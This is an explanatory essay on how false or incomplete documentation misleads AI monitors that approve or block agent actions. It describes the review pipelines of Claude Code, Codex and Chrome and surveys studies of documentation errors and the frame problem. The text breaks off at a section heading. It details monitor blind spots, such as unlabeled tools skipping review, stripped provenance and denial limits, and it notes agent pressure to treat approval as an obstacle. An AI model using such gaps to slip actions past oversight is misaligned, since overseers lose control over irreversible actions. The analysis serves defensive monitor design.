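# How incomplete documentation undermines model-based judgments of an agent action's impact

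## How a model judges an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer system, for instance by editing files, running commands or changing database records. Some of these actions are hard to undo, and people who have to approve them one at a time soon stop reading closely. Developers have therefore begun to put a second model, called a monitor, between the agent and the system. The monitor judges a proposed action before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. To judge well, the monitor must predict the action's effects, often with little to go on besides documentation. Documentation is text that describes what software does, such as reference manuals, manual pages, code comments and the short descriptions that accompany an agent's tools. It can be wrong or leave out things that matter, so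 a monitor that relies on it may approve a harmful action or block a harmless one.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents work in a loop. The model takes in a request and chooses an action, a tool runs, and the tool's output goes back to the model to inform its next choice. Each action is a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes), a tool call or an API request. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls through which one program uses another. A calendar service's API, for example, might have one call that creates an event and another that deletes it. Tools often do little more than make such calls. The developer gives the model a tool's name, its input format and some text about its purpose, and the model calls the tool by writing out the name and input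 values. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard that servers follow to offer tools.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for having a separate model judge an agent's actions, rather than the agent itself, because the agent's training rewards finishing the task and so creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. Honest mistakes are also a reason to use a separate model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists them among the threats and gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing.

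### What an action does and how much it matters

Suppose a company asks its agent to free up space in the team's online storage, and the agent proposes the call `delete_folder(path="/projects/2023")`. The storage's state is the data, settings and automatic rules present before the call, and the call changes that state into a new one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) model an agent's steps this way in *PROBGUARD*. In simplified notation, (v, a) → v′ means that action a, executed in state v, produces state v′.

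An effect is any change the action makes to stored data, settings, resources or the outside world. In the notation, the effects are the differences between v and v′ that a causes. The agent chose the deletion to remove the folder and its files, and any other effect is a side effect. If an outside partner has a link to one of the files, the link stops working. If the company has a rule that mirrors every deletion to a second storage site, the backup copy is deleted too. The effects depend on v as well as a, because the same call would leave the backup intact in a company without the mirroring rule.

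An action's impact is how much its effects matter, given their severity, their reach and whether anyone can undo them. A list of changes is not enough to judge it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools into four kinds. Pure tools compute a result from their inputs, read tools look at the state, write tools change it in a way that someone can correct later, and destructive tools change it irreversibly. Whether a tool counts as write or destructive depends on the consequence of the change, not the mechanism. Sending an email is destructive by this standard, since nobody can make the recipients unread it, although all that changes in the mailbox is one added message.

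Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the harm in past sessions on a numerical scale. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm, such as a leak of all the company's source code, scores 10. The folder deletion is hard to place on this scale. It is a nuisance at worst if the files stay in a trash folder for a month, but if there is no trash folder and the backup is gone too, the company has lost its 2023 projects.

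### From proposal to verdict

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, give the judgment a compact form:

y = f(a, H, u, T)

The monitor f takes the proposed action a, the history H of earlier actions and their results, the user's request u, and the tool's specification T (its description and any constraints on its use). The output y labels the action safe, controversial or unsafe. T is included only "if available", and the formula for TS-Guard, the monitor that Mou and colleagues trained, omits it.

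Deployed products filter actions before any reach the monitor, and most never do. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules about what to allow and deny, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. It then approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory, with some exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the monitor. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and the monitor reviews only requests to do more than the agent may do without approval. For outside tools, whether such a request arises can depend on the tool's own labels. OpenAI says Codex can ask for approval of app tool calls that "advertise side effects", so the monitor might never review calls to a tool that changes data but isn't labeled as doing so.

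When the monitor receives a call, it has to work out what the call would do. Anthropic instructs its monitor to evaluate an action's real-world impact, not just its surface text. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the monitor should evaluate the script. If the agent chains several commands together, the monitor should treat the chain as one action. This is a good defense against a dangerous command in a harmless-looking wrapper, but it doesn't provide information about what a command does inside someone else's service. The monitor can't inspect the code that carries out `delete_folder`, for example, because that code is on the storage provider's servers.

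Then the monitor weighs the predicted effects. Anthropic's monitor is instructed to check a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then whether the user authorized this particular action. Under these instructions, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion, and by the same standard "free up space" probably does not authorize the loss of a year's projects. OpenAI's monitor considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, according to Trębacz and colleagues. These judgments are separate from whether the agent wrote the call correctly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) makes this distinction explicit: a well-formed refund call may still be impermissible, depending on what the database contains, what the user has seen, or whether someone has already attempted the refund.

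These steps are a logical order, and a real monitor need not write them out. Anthropic's monitor first outputs a single yes-or-no token without reasoning, and it reasons in writing only about actions that this first pass flags. If the first pass approves an action, there is no written record of any prediction behind the approval.

Finally, the model approves or blocks the action. An approved action runs. If the action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten among the last fifty reviews.

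### What current monitors receive

A monitor may receive the user's task, the conversation, the tool's description, longer manuals and the results of earlier actions. It also draws on its training, which presumably covers common commands much better than one company's internal tools. It often lacks direct evidence from the system: the tool's code, the live data and the automatic rules that other people have set up. The information available varies a good deal between products.

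Claude Code's monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. (This applies when Claude Code sends the review request itself; in many sessions Anthropic's servers do the review instead.) The software removes all tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. It also removes the agent's prose and the descriptions attached to its tool calls, since the agent's prose could lead the monitor to approve an action it should block. As a result, the monitor loses track of where details came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", for example, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation.

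Anthropic has since given the monitor back some facts about the system. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor. Before the agent sends code to a repository, another check determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same transfer can be routine in one case and a leak in another. The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder the variable names, so if nothing in the conversation gives the variable a value, the monitor cannot determine which folder would be deleted. In that case, it blocks the command by default until the user names the exact path or the agent writes that path into the command.

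Codex gives its monitor more text. OpenAI lists user messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request for approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The monitor can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. In a March 2026 revision of the open-source code, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, a request about a shell command contains the command, the working directory, the permissions involved and the agent's justification if it wrote one. A request about an MCP tool call contains the server, the tool's name, title and description, the arguments, some details of the connector, and up to three hints that mark the tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world". It does not include the tool's code. If the tool has no description or hints, Codex sends the request without them.

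Of the three, the User Alignment Critic in Google's Chrome browser receives the least information. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that it receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so that a malicious page cannot manipulate it directly. Parker does not itemize the metadata. Parker concedes that the critic has less context but says its job is also simpler, mainly to decide whether the action serves the user's stated goal. That seems fair for this job, but metadata about a click on "Confirm" may well not show whether the click also starts a monthly subscription. As a separate safeguard for such cases, the agent tries to get the user's permission before purchases, payments and messages.

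Some research systems give the monitor more of the state. The monitor in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the current state of the interface along with the instruction and the candidate action. The monitor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built predicts danger from a model of states learned from past runs. An interface would still not show the company's mirroring rule unless someone had the right settings page open.

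### Stated effects and actual effects

Let D be the set of effects that the documentation available to the monitor states for a call, and let A be the set of effects that occur when the call runs. The text of the documentation determines D, while the code and the state together determine A. Suppose the monitor's description of the storage tool reads "Deletes a folder and its contents. Deleted files stay in the trash for 30 days," but the provider has since removed the trash.

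| Effect of the call | In D (stated) | In A (occurs) |
|---|---|---|
| The folder and its files disappear | yes | yes |
| A recoverable copy goes to the trash | yes | no |
| Partners' links to the files stop working | no | yes |
| The mirroring rule deletes the backup copy | no | yes |

A false statement, as with the trash, puts an effect in D that is not in A, while an omission, as with the links and the backup, leaves an effect in A that is not in D. The effects on the links and the backup are undeclared side effects, meaning side effects that the documentation available to the monitor does not state. Comparing the sets does not distinguish an omission from a false denial. If the manual said that links survive a deletion, the sets would still show only an effect missing from D, even though the manual would be false and not just incomplete.

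Both false statements and omissions in documentation can make an action look safer or more harmful than it is. Describing a trash folder that doesn't exist makes the deletion look safer, while a false warning that deletion is permanent would make it look worse and might lead the model to block it needlessly. Omissions can mislead in either direction because a manual may leave out a safeguard as easily as a hazard.

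Errors of this sort can also pass into labels that seem more reliable than the text they are based on. *POLAR* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to draft provisional labels for a tool from its description, such as whether another action can reverse it, or can do so only within some bound. The prompt warns that the description is untrusted and that the model should use it only to infer the tool's mechanics. This warning guards against planted instructions but not against false statements about the mechanics, so the claim about the 30-day trash would go straight into the label.

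A monitor's prediction can differ from A for at least five reasons, which need different remedies. The text may be false, as it is about the trash, in which case someone has to correct it. The text may also omit something. For example, perhaps no page the provider ever published describes what happens to links.

A poor tool description is a separate problem, because the provider's manual may cover the links in full while the two sentences written for agents leave them out. Only the text that reaches the monitor counts for D. Kovalenko and Redchych encountered a version of this problem with agents. Every tool in their test environment carried an accurate declaration of its effects, but the first models they trained saw only each tool's name, description and parameters, so they couldn't use the declarations.

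The company set up the mirroring rule and the provider doesn't know about it, so no improvement to the provider's manual would put it in D. The local system determines effects of this kind, and someone has to inspect that system to find them.

Finally, the monitor can misapply a correct description. For example, a description may correctly state that deleting a shared folder removes it for every member, but the monitor mistakes `/projects/2023` for the agent's own scratch space and approves the deletion. More documentation might not have helped, since the monitor already had the sentence it needed.

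## False and outdated statements in software documentation

A statement in documentation is false if it contradicts what the code does. The Java library Apache Commons Lang has a function, `startsWithAny`, that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation described the check as case-insensitive, so "HELLO World!" should have counted as beginning with "hell". But the function was case-sensitive and found no match. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) suspect in *CASCADE* that someone copied the phrase from a neighboring function that does ignore case. The developers later fixed the documentation by changing one word.

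An outdated statement is also false, but it was true of an earlier version. A guide in the Linux kernel's documentation listed a field named `mmap` for device driver developers to fill in. A developer renamed the field to `mmap_prepare` but didn't update the guide. In *READU*, Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026) found the mismatch with an automatic detector, and the maintainers accepted their correction.

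A monitor gets no warning of either error, but programmers are likely to notice one sooner than the other. A driver that uses the old field name should fail to compile, so its author learns of the problem almost at once. A program that relies on `startsWithAny` to ignore case will run normally and sometimes give wrong answers.

### How an error becomes permanent

Most projects check their code automatically but hardly check their comments and manuals. When a developer changes what a function does, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, doesn't process either one. The project's tests compare the function's results with values that developers wrote in advance. If the change was deliberate, the developer updates those values and all the tests pass. A colleague who reviews the commit (a recorded change to a project's files) usually looks at the lines that changed, which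 don't include a sentence that should have been updated but wasn't.

Outdated statements are often in files stored far from the code they describe. In the Linux case, the field was in one directory and the guide in another. Baek and colleagues found 244 documentation errors in six projects, 228 of them outside the front-page READMEs. One was in the Italian translation of the Linux requirements, which still listed version 1.78.0 of a tool after the English page had changed to 1.85.0.

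A reviewer who compares the documentation with the code can still miss a contradiction. For example, `startsWithAny` relies on other functions, several calls deeper, to compare the letters, so nothing in its own body conflicts with the comment. Statements about outside services can also become outdated even if the project hasn't changed, because a service's owner can move a download or drop a feature at any time.

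Once documentation is wrong, it stays wrong until a reader notices the error and reports it. Baek and colleagues' detector was meant to find only errors that a particular commit had introduced, but it kept finding older ones. Before the last filtering step, 125 of its false alarms were plausible mismatches that predated the commit. In AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, one page listed version 16.10 of the Node.js runtime as acceptable when the project required version 22.

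The programming language Rust is a partial exception, because its standard tools can run the code examples in documentation as tests. These tests can catch examples that no longer work, but they don't check the surrounding text.

### What developers report

Uddin and Robillard (2015), in *How API Documentation Fails*, surveyed 323 software professionals at IBM in two rounds. In the first round, 69 people gave 179 examples of good and bad documentation, of which 89 were of bad documentation. Uddin and Robillard set aside ten of the 89 as too general or unclear and sorted the rest into ten kinds of problem. Incompleteness came up in 20 examples and ambiguity in 16. Only six examples involved outdated text, and four involved incorrect text.

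One respondent used a scheduling trigger that was documented as accepting the same format as crontab, the standard Unix table of timed jobs, but it supported only part of that format. Another had trouble with HBase, a database whose `getServers()` call returned a collection of servers in version 0.90 and a number in version 0.92.

In the second round, 254 other developers and architects rated how often they had encountered each problem in the past three months and how severe the latest instance was. Ambiguity was common, and 42 of the 158 people who had an opinion encountered it frequently. Respondents seldom saw incorrect content, but when they did, they rated it "severe" (it wasted a lot of their time) or a "blocker" (they gave up and picked another API). Uddin and Robillard concluded that incompleteness, ambiguity and incorrectness most needed attention.

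These counts reflect what people noticed and remembered. Developers tend to discover a false statement when something breaks, so a survey will miss those that nobody has relied on yet. The response rate was only about 10% in the first round and 24% in the second, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to reply.

*Software Documentation Automation and Challenges* (Aghajani, 2020) describes a search for documentation-related keywords in issue reports, proposed code changes, mailing lists and the programming forum Stack Overflow. The search produced about 806,000 candidates. Six researchers read a sample of 878, found 824 relevant, and derived a taxonomy of 162 types of issue. Its four main branches cover the documentation's content, how that content is presented, how people produce documentation, and the tools they use. False and outdated statements belong to the first branch.

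The figure of 162 counts the kinds of complaint and doesn't measure how common each one is. The shares in the sample can't be read as frequencies either, because the sample wasn't proportional. The researchers planned to read 96 threads each from Stack Overflow and the mailing lists, where a proportional sample would have included 24 from Stack Overflow and 6 from the mailing lists. This was sensible for a taxonomy, since it kept issue reports and code changes from dominating the sample.

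Complaints also don't establish that bad documentation causes bugs. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs* (Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues) looked for such an effect in about 14,000 Java projects that use 75 popular libraries. The researchers used a tool to find library functions whose name, documentation and code disagree. Some of these functions do less than the text promises, some do more, and some do the opposite. When developers called one of them for the first time, they were 29% more likely to introduce a bug than with other functions. But when the researchers examined cases by hand, they found no sign that the disagreement had contributed to the bugs.

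This is evidence against treating every mismatch as dangerous, but it may not apply to monitors. A developer who misreads a manual can run the code, see an odd result and correct the call before anyone else is affected, whereas a monitor has to judge a deletion before there is any result to see.

### Comparing text with code

*Detecting API documentation errors* (Zhong and Su, 2013) presents DocRef, a tool that compares documentation with code directly. It extracts the names of functions and other code elements from the text and its examples, then checks whether those names exist in the library. In the latest documentation of five widely used libraries, DocRef found more than 1,000 new errors, such as broken names and obsolete code samples. The libraries' developers have confirmed and fixed many of them. Because DocRef checks only names, it can miss false descriptions of what functions do,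 such as a sentence about a 30-day trash folder that no longer exists.

Tan, Wagner and Treude built a tool called DOCER for a related problem, documentation that refers to code that no longer exists. It relies on a regular expression, a fixed pattern for matching text. When Baek and colleagues ran it on the 6,000 commits in their own study, it raised only a few alerts, all of them wrong. Other tools found plenty of errors in the same commits, so this result shows that the pattern is brittle rather than that such references are rare.

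Rules stated in documentation are harder to check than names. Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing APIs documentation and code to detect directive defects*, studied directives, which are conditions on how to call a function, such as a requirement that an input not be empty. They translate the rules in the text and the conditions in the code into logical formulas and look for conflicts between them. If a manual wrongly states that a function rejects an empty folder name, a monitor might approve a call with an empty name, assuming the call would fail harmlessly.

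Comments inside the code have the same problem. Tan and colleagues' iComment (2007) searched C and C++ programs for comments with words such as "must" and "should", kept the rules about locks and which functions to call, and checked the code against them. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) write that 61% of the reports from their tool, DocPrism, were correct. Wen and colleagues (2019) tracked changes to comments through the history of Java projects and labeled a subset by hand. Kiecker and colleagues used those categories but not the data, because many of the samples involved newly added comments or weren't errors.

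A mismatch between code and documentation doesn't show which one is wrong. In *AURC*, Hu, Liang and colleagues examined ten popular codebases and found more errors in the code than in the documents, even though developers test code and seldom check prose. They found 529 new bugs in the code and 224 defects in the documents, and maintainers accepted 222 of their code patches and 76 of their document patches. Which one is wrong doesn't matter to a monitor when an action runs, because the effects follow from the code, bugs included, but it matters later because fixing the code makes the old text true.

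### Detection with language models

Name checks and rule checks cover narrow patterns, whereas a language model can compare any sentence with any piece of code. Detectors are judged by their precision, the share of their reports that are correct, and their recall, the share of actual errors that they find.

Xu and colleagues collected 1,991 documented functions, about 100 from each of 20 popular projects in four programming languages, and asked models to find inconsistencies between the documentation and the code. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 90% of the functions and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. Many of the reports were about details missing from the documentation, and almost all documentation leaves out details. Their tool, DocPrism, has the model sort its findings into documented features that the code lacks, direct contradictions, and details missing from the documentation.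 Ordinary software then discards the findings about missing details, which reduced the share of flagged functions to 17%.

Xu and colleagues manually checked all 337 functions that DocPrism flagged and confirmed a false statement in 211 of them, a precision of 0.63. In one case, from the open-source development tool Hoppscotch, a comment said that a function returned the highest position number in a list plus one, but the function returned the highest number itself. Most of DocPrism's mistakes came from faulty reasoning about the code or text, or from not knowing what another function did. The researchers measured recall only on a separate set of 52 Python functions that they had labeled beforehand. Recall was 0.71, but DocPrism flagged only about seven functions in that set, so the figure depends on few cases.

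Kiecker and colleagues' tool, CASCADE, supplies the tests that projects normally lack. It has a model write tests from a function's documentation, then runs them on the real function. A failure might mean that the documentation is wrong or just that the model wrote a bad test, so the model also writes a new version of the function from the same documentation, and CASCADE runs the same tests on that version. It reports an error only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse. For `startsWithAny`, a test that "HELLO World!" begins with "hell" fails on the real function and passes on a version written to match the comment.

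To evaluate CASCADE, the researchers read 4,474 commits in 28 Java projects and found 71 functions that they could still run and whose false documentation the projects' developers had corrected. They tested CASCADE on these and the 71 corrected versions. It found 15 of the 71 errors, a recall of 0.21, and raised two false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.88. Precision fell to 0.39 when they tested it with nine correct functions for every faulty one, a ratio they consider more realistic.

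The drop follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of functions with faulty documentation, r the recall, and q the share of correct functions that the tool flags by mistake. Then:

precision = rp / (rp + q(1 − p))

CASCADE flagged 31 of the 814 correct functions in the full dataset, so q is about 0.04. With r = 0.21 and p = 0.1, the formula gives a precision of about 0.38, close to the measured value. If only 1% of functions had faulty documentation, about one report in twenty would be correct. Kiecker and colleagues note that nobody knows what share of functions in real projects have faulty documentation, so a team can't use a benchmark's precision to estimate how many of its own alerts are correct.

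READU, the detector that caught the Linux error, checks changes instead of single functions. One model-based agent compares a project's guides with the rest of the project, another compares them with outside facts such as the current behavior of other software, and a final step filters their reports. Baek and colleagues ran it on the 1,000 most recent commits from each of six popular projects. READU found 244 errors and raised 81 false alarms, for a precision of 75%. They reported 66 errors to the projects, including some from an earlier run, and maintainers confirmed 44. They did not report recall because they had no full list of errors. Two other agents in the comparison found 78 errors that READU missed, although 23 of those were only typos or formatting slips.

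*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, 2025) presents a model trained specifically to detect whether an old comment still fits after a code change, based on the structure of the change. On two public benchmarks, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 4% to 11% higher than those of fine-tuned language models such as Code Llama.

Gains on a benchmark may not carry over to real projects. Xu and colleagues tested C4RLLaMA, a fine-tuned model that had led an established benchmark. They measured its precision at 0.83 on that benchmark but 0.08 on functions from real projects paired with their actual documentation, where it flagged every function. The model had apparently learned to recognize something other than false comments. The benchmark's faulty examples pair an old comment with newer code after developers had changed both, so the two never existed together in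 any project.

All these results come from small or older models. CASCADE used GPT-4.1 mini for its main results, and READU used DeepSeek V4 Flash. Baek and colleagues left out stronger models because of the cost, but expect that they might do better. The precision and recall figures describe particular tools, so they are best not read as limits on what a current model could detect.

### Why there is no single error rate

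It is tempting to average these results into a general error rate for documentation. The table shows why that wouldn't mean anything.

| Source | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uddin and Robillard | Bad examples that developers volunteered | 4 incorrect and 6 outdated, out of 79 |
| Aghajani | Types of issue in 824 online discussions | 162 |
| Zhong and Su | Errors in the documentation of five libraries | More than 1,000 |
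| Hu and colleagues | Document defects in ten codebases | 224 |
| Baek and colleagues | New documentation errors in 6,000 commits | 244 |
| Xu and colleagues | Functions with a confirmed false statement | 211 of 1,991 |
| Kiecker and colleagues | Functions with a confirmed mismatch, in nine projects | 30 of 7,756 |

The survey and the taxonomy can't provide an error rate because they leave out documentation that nobody complained about. The totals for libraries and codebases can't provide one either, because they don't include the number of correct statements. A large library with 200 errors may well have better documentation than a small one with 50.

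Baek and colleagues use commits as their denominator, but many of those commits have no bearing on the documentation. The 244 errors they count include 48 cases in which a guide didn't mention a new feature or parameter, so the total mixes omissions with false statements. The errors are also spread very unevenly across the six projects. Ollama, a program for running language models, had 120, while the web library React and the machine-learning library TensorFlow had three each, so an average over the six wouldn't describe any of them.

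Xu and colleagues and Kiecker and colleagues both counted functions, so their results are the easiest to compare, but one is 11% and the other 0.4%. The lower figure comes from CASCADE, which can report only errors that a test exposes and found just a fifth of the known errors in its own benchmark. Correcting for that would raise 0.4% to about 2%, still far below 11%. The two studies also used different projects, models and standards for what counts as an error. The nine projects behind the lower figure are ones where CASCADE had found something, so including the rest would probably widen the gap.

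Several of these studies found so many errors because they drew their data from places where errors were likely. Uddin and Robillard asked for bad examples, Aghajani's data came from people discussing documentation problems, and Kiecker and colleagues built their benchmark from errors that developers had already fixed. These studies can show which errors exist and how much they bother people, but not how common they are.

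The objection is much weaker against the 11%. Xu and colleagues chose projects by popularity and recent activity, then randomly selected documented functions without knowing whether any of the documentation was wrong. They checked only the functions that DocPrism flagged, so any errors among the other 1,654 would raise the figure. One person labeled most of the cases, but two people independently labeled 200, and their agreement was substantial. Popular projects also have many readers who might catch a mistake. A company's internal tools have far fewer, but Xu and colleagues sampled only open-source projects, so we can only guess whether the documentation of internal tools is worse.

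The share of descriptions that would mislead a monitor about impact could be well below 11%. Of the 352 individual errors that Xu and colleagues confirmed, 47% were conflicts over what a function does and 30% were features that the code lacked. The rest mostly concerned parameters, types and names, which seldom matter to a judgment about impact. Many of the conflicts over behavior may not matter either. An off-by-one result, for example, doesn't delete anything. The categories don't separate false statements about what a function changes, deletes or sends from other errors, so they don't give the exact share. The 11% excludes effects that the documentation never mentions, because DocPrism discards such findings by design.

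## What software documentation leaves out

An omission, unlike a false statement, doesn't contradict the code. Suppose the storage provider's whole page for `delete_folder` reads "Deletes a folder and its contents." This is true, so a tool that compares the page with the code would find no error. But the page leaves out what happens to older versions of the files and whether everyone who had access to the folder gets an email. The monitor still has to decide how to treat the missing information.

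### Two readings of silence

Under the closed reading, anything the documentation doesn't mention stays unchanged, so the deletion removes the folder and its contents, the older versions survive, and nobody gets an email. Under the open reading, anything the documentation doesn't mention may or may not change. The older versions might be deleted too, and a monitor would need another source of information to determine whether they were.

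People routinely assume that an action has no important effects beyond those described. If the label on a switch reads "hall light", nobody expects the switch to unlock the front door as well. Documentation would be nearly useless without this assumption, because no text can list everything that a call leaves unchanged. But the assumption works only if the writer knew about every important effect and thought each one worth mentioning.

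The open reading avoids that assumption, but a monitor that applied it strictly could never approve anything, because a call that is supposed to only return the current time might also empty the trash. MCP leans toward the open reading by treating a tool without labels as possibly destructive.

Which reading is closer to the truth depends on how often writers leave effects out. Take one kind of effect, such as sending an email to outsiders. Let e be the share of calls that have this effect, and let m be the share of those calls whose documentation doesn't mention it. Leaving aside false statements and explicit denials, the chance that a call has the effect when its documentation is silent is:

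P(effect | silence) = em / (1 − e + em)

If m is 0, the result is 0, and the closed reading is correct. If m is 1, the result is e, the monitor's estimate without any documentation, and the open reading is correct. Suppose that 5% of calls send an email to outsiders and that the documentation omits this for nine in ten of them. When the documentation doesn't mention such an email, the formula gives about a 4.5% chance that the call sends one, which is barely below the original 5%. A monitor that uses the closed reading would judge about 95% of these undocumented cases correctly, but it would miss nine in ten of the calls that send email.

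The value of m probably differs a lot between effects. Writers usually mention what a call is for, so m should be close to 0 for the folder's disappearance. It could be close to 1 for effects the writer wasn't thinking about.

### The frame problem

One remedy would be to list what each call leaves unchanged, but this is hard to do. Artificial intelligence researchers found this in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could work out the results. Describing what an action changes was not enough. If a robot picked up a cup, the program could prove that the robot held the cup but not that the door was still open, because no statement connected the action with the door. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact.

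Software specifications have the same problem, which is the subject of a paper by Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*. A specification is a precise statement of what a procedure must do. It usually consists of conditions that must hold before the call and conditions that must hold after it. Here is one for `delete_folder(p)`, with v and v′ again as the states before and after the call, for a folder without subfolders:

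```
before:   p ∈ folders(v)
after:    folders(v′) = folders(v) − {p}
          files(v′)   = files(v) − contents(p, v)
```

The first line requires the folder to exist. The other two state that the folder and the files in it are gone and that every other folder and file is still there. Nothing in these lines limits what happens to the rest of the system. A procedure that deleted the folder and also canceled the company's subscription would satisfy all three. To exclude that, the writer has to add a line for every other kind of data:

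```
          versions(v′)     = versions(v)
          links(v′)        = links(v)
          members(v′)      = members(v)
          subscription(v′) = subscription(v)
          ...
```

If a service has n procedures and k kinds of data, a full set of specifications needs about n × k statements. With 40 procedures and 60 kinds of data, that makes 2,400. If each procedure changes three kinds of data, 120 of the statements describe changes and the other 2,280 state that something stays the same. When the provider adds comments on files as a 61st kind of data, someone has to go back through all 40 procedures. No documentation team will do this much work, even though it would have some value. Whoever wrote the `versions` line, for example, would have to check whether older versions survive.

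Some specification languages avoid this with a single line, such as "modifies: folders, files", which means that everything else stays unchanged and so makes the closed reading part of the specification. The writer can also list, for each kind of data, the only procedures that can change it, which would suit a monitor checking what could affect the backups. Both kinds of list have to be complete, but the provider has no way to include the company's mirroring rule.

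A program can also apply the closed reading as a default. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed a rule under which a fact still holds after an action unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the rule remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers (programs that search for a way to make a set of logical statements true) vindicated it. Important applications now build on it. This is good evidence for the default as a way of reasoning, but the rule relies on a list of changes, which someone writes knowing that the program will treat it as complete. People who write manual pages usually haven't agreed to have them read that way.

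### What reference documentation usually contains

In *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation*, Maalej and Robillard (2013) examined the content of 5,574 documentation units, randomly sampled from the standard Java libraries and Microsoft's .NET platform. A unit is the text attached to one element, such as a class or a method. Seventeen trained coders rated the units for 12 kinds of content, with two coders rating each unit independently. The table gives some of the results for members, which are mainly the methods and fields inside classes. A unit can have several kinds of content, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

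| Kind of content | Java members | .NET members |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality and behavior | 64.0% | 67.6% |
| Uninformative text | 43.3% | 51.0% |
| Structure (how elements relate) | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Directives (rules for use) | 10.1% | 8.7% |
| Control flow (what triggers what) | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Code examples | 2.2% | 13.9% |
| Quality and internal aspects | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The first row is lower than one might expect, partly because the study's *Coding Guide* is strict. Text counts as a description of behavior only if it adds something to the element's name and signature. For a method named `getTitle`, "Returns the title" doesn't count. By this standard, about 30% of the methods on both platforms had no description of behavior. Many of them may not need one, but a page that described `delete_folder` only as "Deletes the folder" would also count as having none.

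These ratings are somewhat unreliable. Two coders agreed about functionality on 70% of the units, and chance would have produced about 57%. Maalej and Robillard also recorded unresolved cases as lacking the content, so the true share of methods without a description may be below 30%. Still, the texts are short. Half of the Java members had 32 words of documentation or fewer, and 140 of the 1,549 sampled had none.

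Side effects don't have their own category among the 12 kinds, and the guide's examples place them under several. It lists a stream that notifies a watcher on closing under functionality, a method that "may cause IO operations" under quality and internal aspects, and a changed folder path that triggers an event under control flow. So adding up the published percentages can't give the share of units that mention a side effect.

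In *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?*, Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues (2011) analyzed the documentation of 4,561 elements in three Java libraries and sorted the directives into 23 kinds. About two-thirds of the elements had at least one directive. This is compatible with the 10% in the table because they used a broader definition, which included guidelines as well as strict rules, and mostly selected text containing words such as "must", "should" and "warn". The most common kind, a rule that an input must not be null (empty), appeared in 13% of the elements, but 531 of the 593 cases came from one library.

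None of the 23 kinds is about side effects either. An earlier taxonomy by Uri Dekel had such a category, but Monperrus and colleagues regarded most of its contents as warnings rather than directives. A directive affects the code a developer has to write, whereas a warning points out an implementation detail or a surprising fact. That distinction suits their purpose, but a monitor doesn't write the call, so it mainly needs the surprising facts.

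Some directives do bear on impact. The Java documentation for deleting a file includes the condition that a directory "must be empty in order to be deleted". With this information, a monitor can infer that the call won't delete a folder full of projects. Otherwise, it might block a harmless cleanup. Occasionally, a directive even specifies what an action must leave unchanged, which is the kind of statement the frame problem calls for. For example, one method for building dialog windows comes with the instruction that it "must not modify the parent's layout", but this doesn't rule out changes to other data.

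### Error codes in Linux

To estimate m, researchers need to list what the software does without relying on its documentation. Error codes can provide such a list because they have fixed names in the code. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file. If the call fails, it returns an error code that indicates the reason, such as a full disk.

*Expect the Unexpected* (Rubio González and Liblit, 2010) compared the error codes listed in the Linux manual pages with those that 42 file-related system calls can return. The study applied static analysis, in which a program examines source code without running it, to 52 file systems (the components that organize files on a disk or network drive). It found more than 1,700 instances of undocumented error codes, with some in every system call and every file system.

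Each of the 1,700 instances is presumably one code from one call on one file system, so a single omission from a manual page could count up to 52 times. There are 2,184 combinations of call and file system, an average of about 0.8 instances per combination. The number doesn't give a value for m, which would also require a count of the codes that the manual pages do list. Some of the instances may be theoretical, because static analysis can include paths through the code that never occur in practice.

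The study suggests how such gaps arise. A manual page normally describes a call once for all file systems, but each file system can implement the call with its own code. Writing a complete page would have meant checking 52 implementations, then checking them again whenever one changed.

### Permissions in Android

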